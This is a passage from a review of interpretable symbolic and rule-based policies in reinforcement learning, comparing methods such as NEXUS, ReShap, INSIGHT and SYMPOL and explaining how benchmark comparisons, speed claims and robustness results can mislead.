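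*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, which describes an earlier version of the method, fitted its Ms. Pac-Man models to only 36 points near the boundaries between actions, whereas *ReShap* uses every state the agent visited.

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, argue that symbolic rules for individual joystick movements become too complex to read. Their system, NEXUS, uses rules only to choose between skills, and a neural network carries out each skill. In Seaquest, for example, a person can read the rule that sends the submarine to the surface when oxygen is low, but not how the network steers it. Emunds and colleagues report returns competitive with deep reinforcement learning, but they supplied the positions of objects directly instead of extracting them from images.

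### How comparisons can mislead

Published comparisons often give one method more chances than the other. If two methods are equally good and their results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten runs of one will beat a single run of the other by about 15 points on average. Kohler and colleagues retested their selected policies on 100 new episodes, which removes luck in the test episodes. But they could choose from five tree sizes and four network sizes, and only one form of linear rule.

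If researchers select and test a policy in the same simulator, they can't tell whether it relies on the simulator's mistakes. In GPRL, the ranking on the pole task changed after the switch from a world model to the original simulator, and it might change again on a physical machine.

Part of a formula's performance also comes from the people who chose the state variables. The pole's angle and angular velocity, for example, are the inputs a short rule needs. DeRAN's formulas did much worse on raw measurements than on concepts defined by experts. Hand-chosen variables help formulas more than they help networks, because a network can often find useful combinations of inputs by itself.

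A method can look good because the neural agent it is compared with is weak. On Lunar Lander, the logistic regression in *ReShap* earned 198% of the return of one neural agent, mainly because that agent was poor. Another agent always took the same action on both Atari games, so copying it was trivial, as the paper acknowledges. After 10 million training steps, INSIGHT's image network scored 1,805 on Seaquest, less than a tenth of the human score, so matching that network does not show that a formula can match the best neural agents.

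The older symbolic methods in the INSIGHT comparison were also at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues took one method's scores from a 2018 paper and had scores for another on only two games. A third method needs hand-written templates, and they adapted a template designed for a different game.

A comparison of performance should include the training and search needed to produce the formula, which are easy to leave out. Acero and Li report that their copies needed only ten minutes of simulated walking per gait, but each expert had first trained for 205 simulated hours. INSIGHT needs trained agents and vision models before its own training. The searches for DSP's formulas and the two-link pendulum's value functions were also long. This much computation may be acceptable for a controller that will run for years.

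### Speed, memory and robustness

A finished formula usually needs far less computation than a network, as with ESPL's adaptive cart-pole rules, and less memory, as with DeRAN. The speed advantage disappears when a network must first process an image. INSIGHT, for example, takes 2 milliseconds per decision, the same as its neural counterpart. Luo and colleagues measured 60 milliseconds for a system based on logical rules, but Kohler and colleagues note that such timings depend heavily on how each program is written.

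Robustness is harder to establish. Formulas have sometimes kept working outside their training data when networks failed, as with EQL's pendulums and the densest dark matter halos. But in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026), this did not hold. On familiar data, its formulas, built from low powers of a few variables, closely matched a network that recognises phases of matter, but the match was poor on artificial data unlike anything in training.

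A readable policy can also fail when conditions change. One of SYMPOL's trees learned to reach a goal that was always in the same corner of a small grid. Its rules showed that it only followed the wall and avoided lava. As the researchers expected from reading those rules, the tree got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The neural policies also got stuck, but the tree's fault was visible before the test. A new tree trained with random positions solved the changed versions.

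Emunds and colleagues report that NEXUS copes better than ordinary deep reinforcement learning when a game becomes easier. For example, removing the enemies from Seaquest sharply lowers the scores of many neural agents. Neural networks carry out the skills in NEXUS, so its advantage probably comes from giving each skill its own goal and not from readable rules alone.

Readability can improve accuracy indirectly. Rudin describes a project to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could understand the logistic regression models. Their comments helped her team find problems in the data and refine the question, which made the predictions more accurate.
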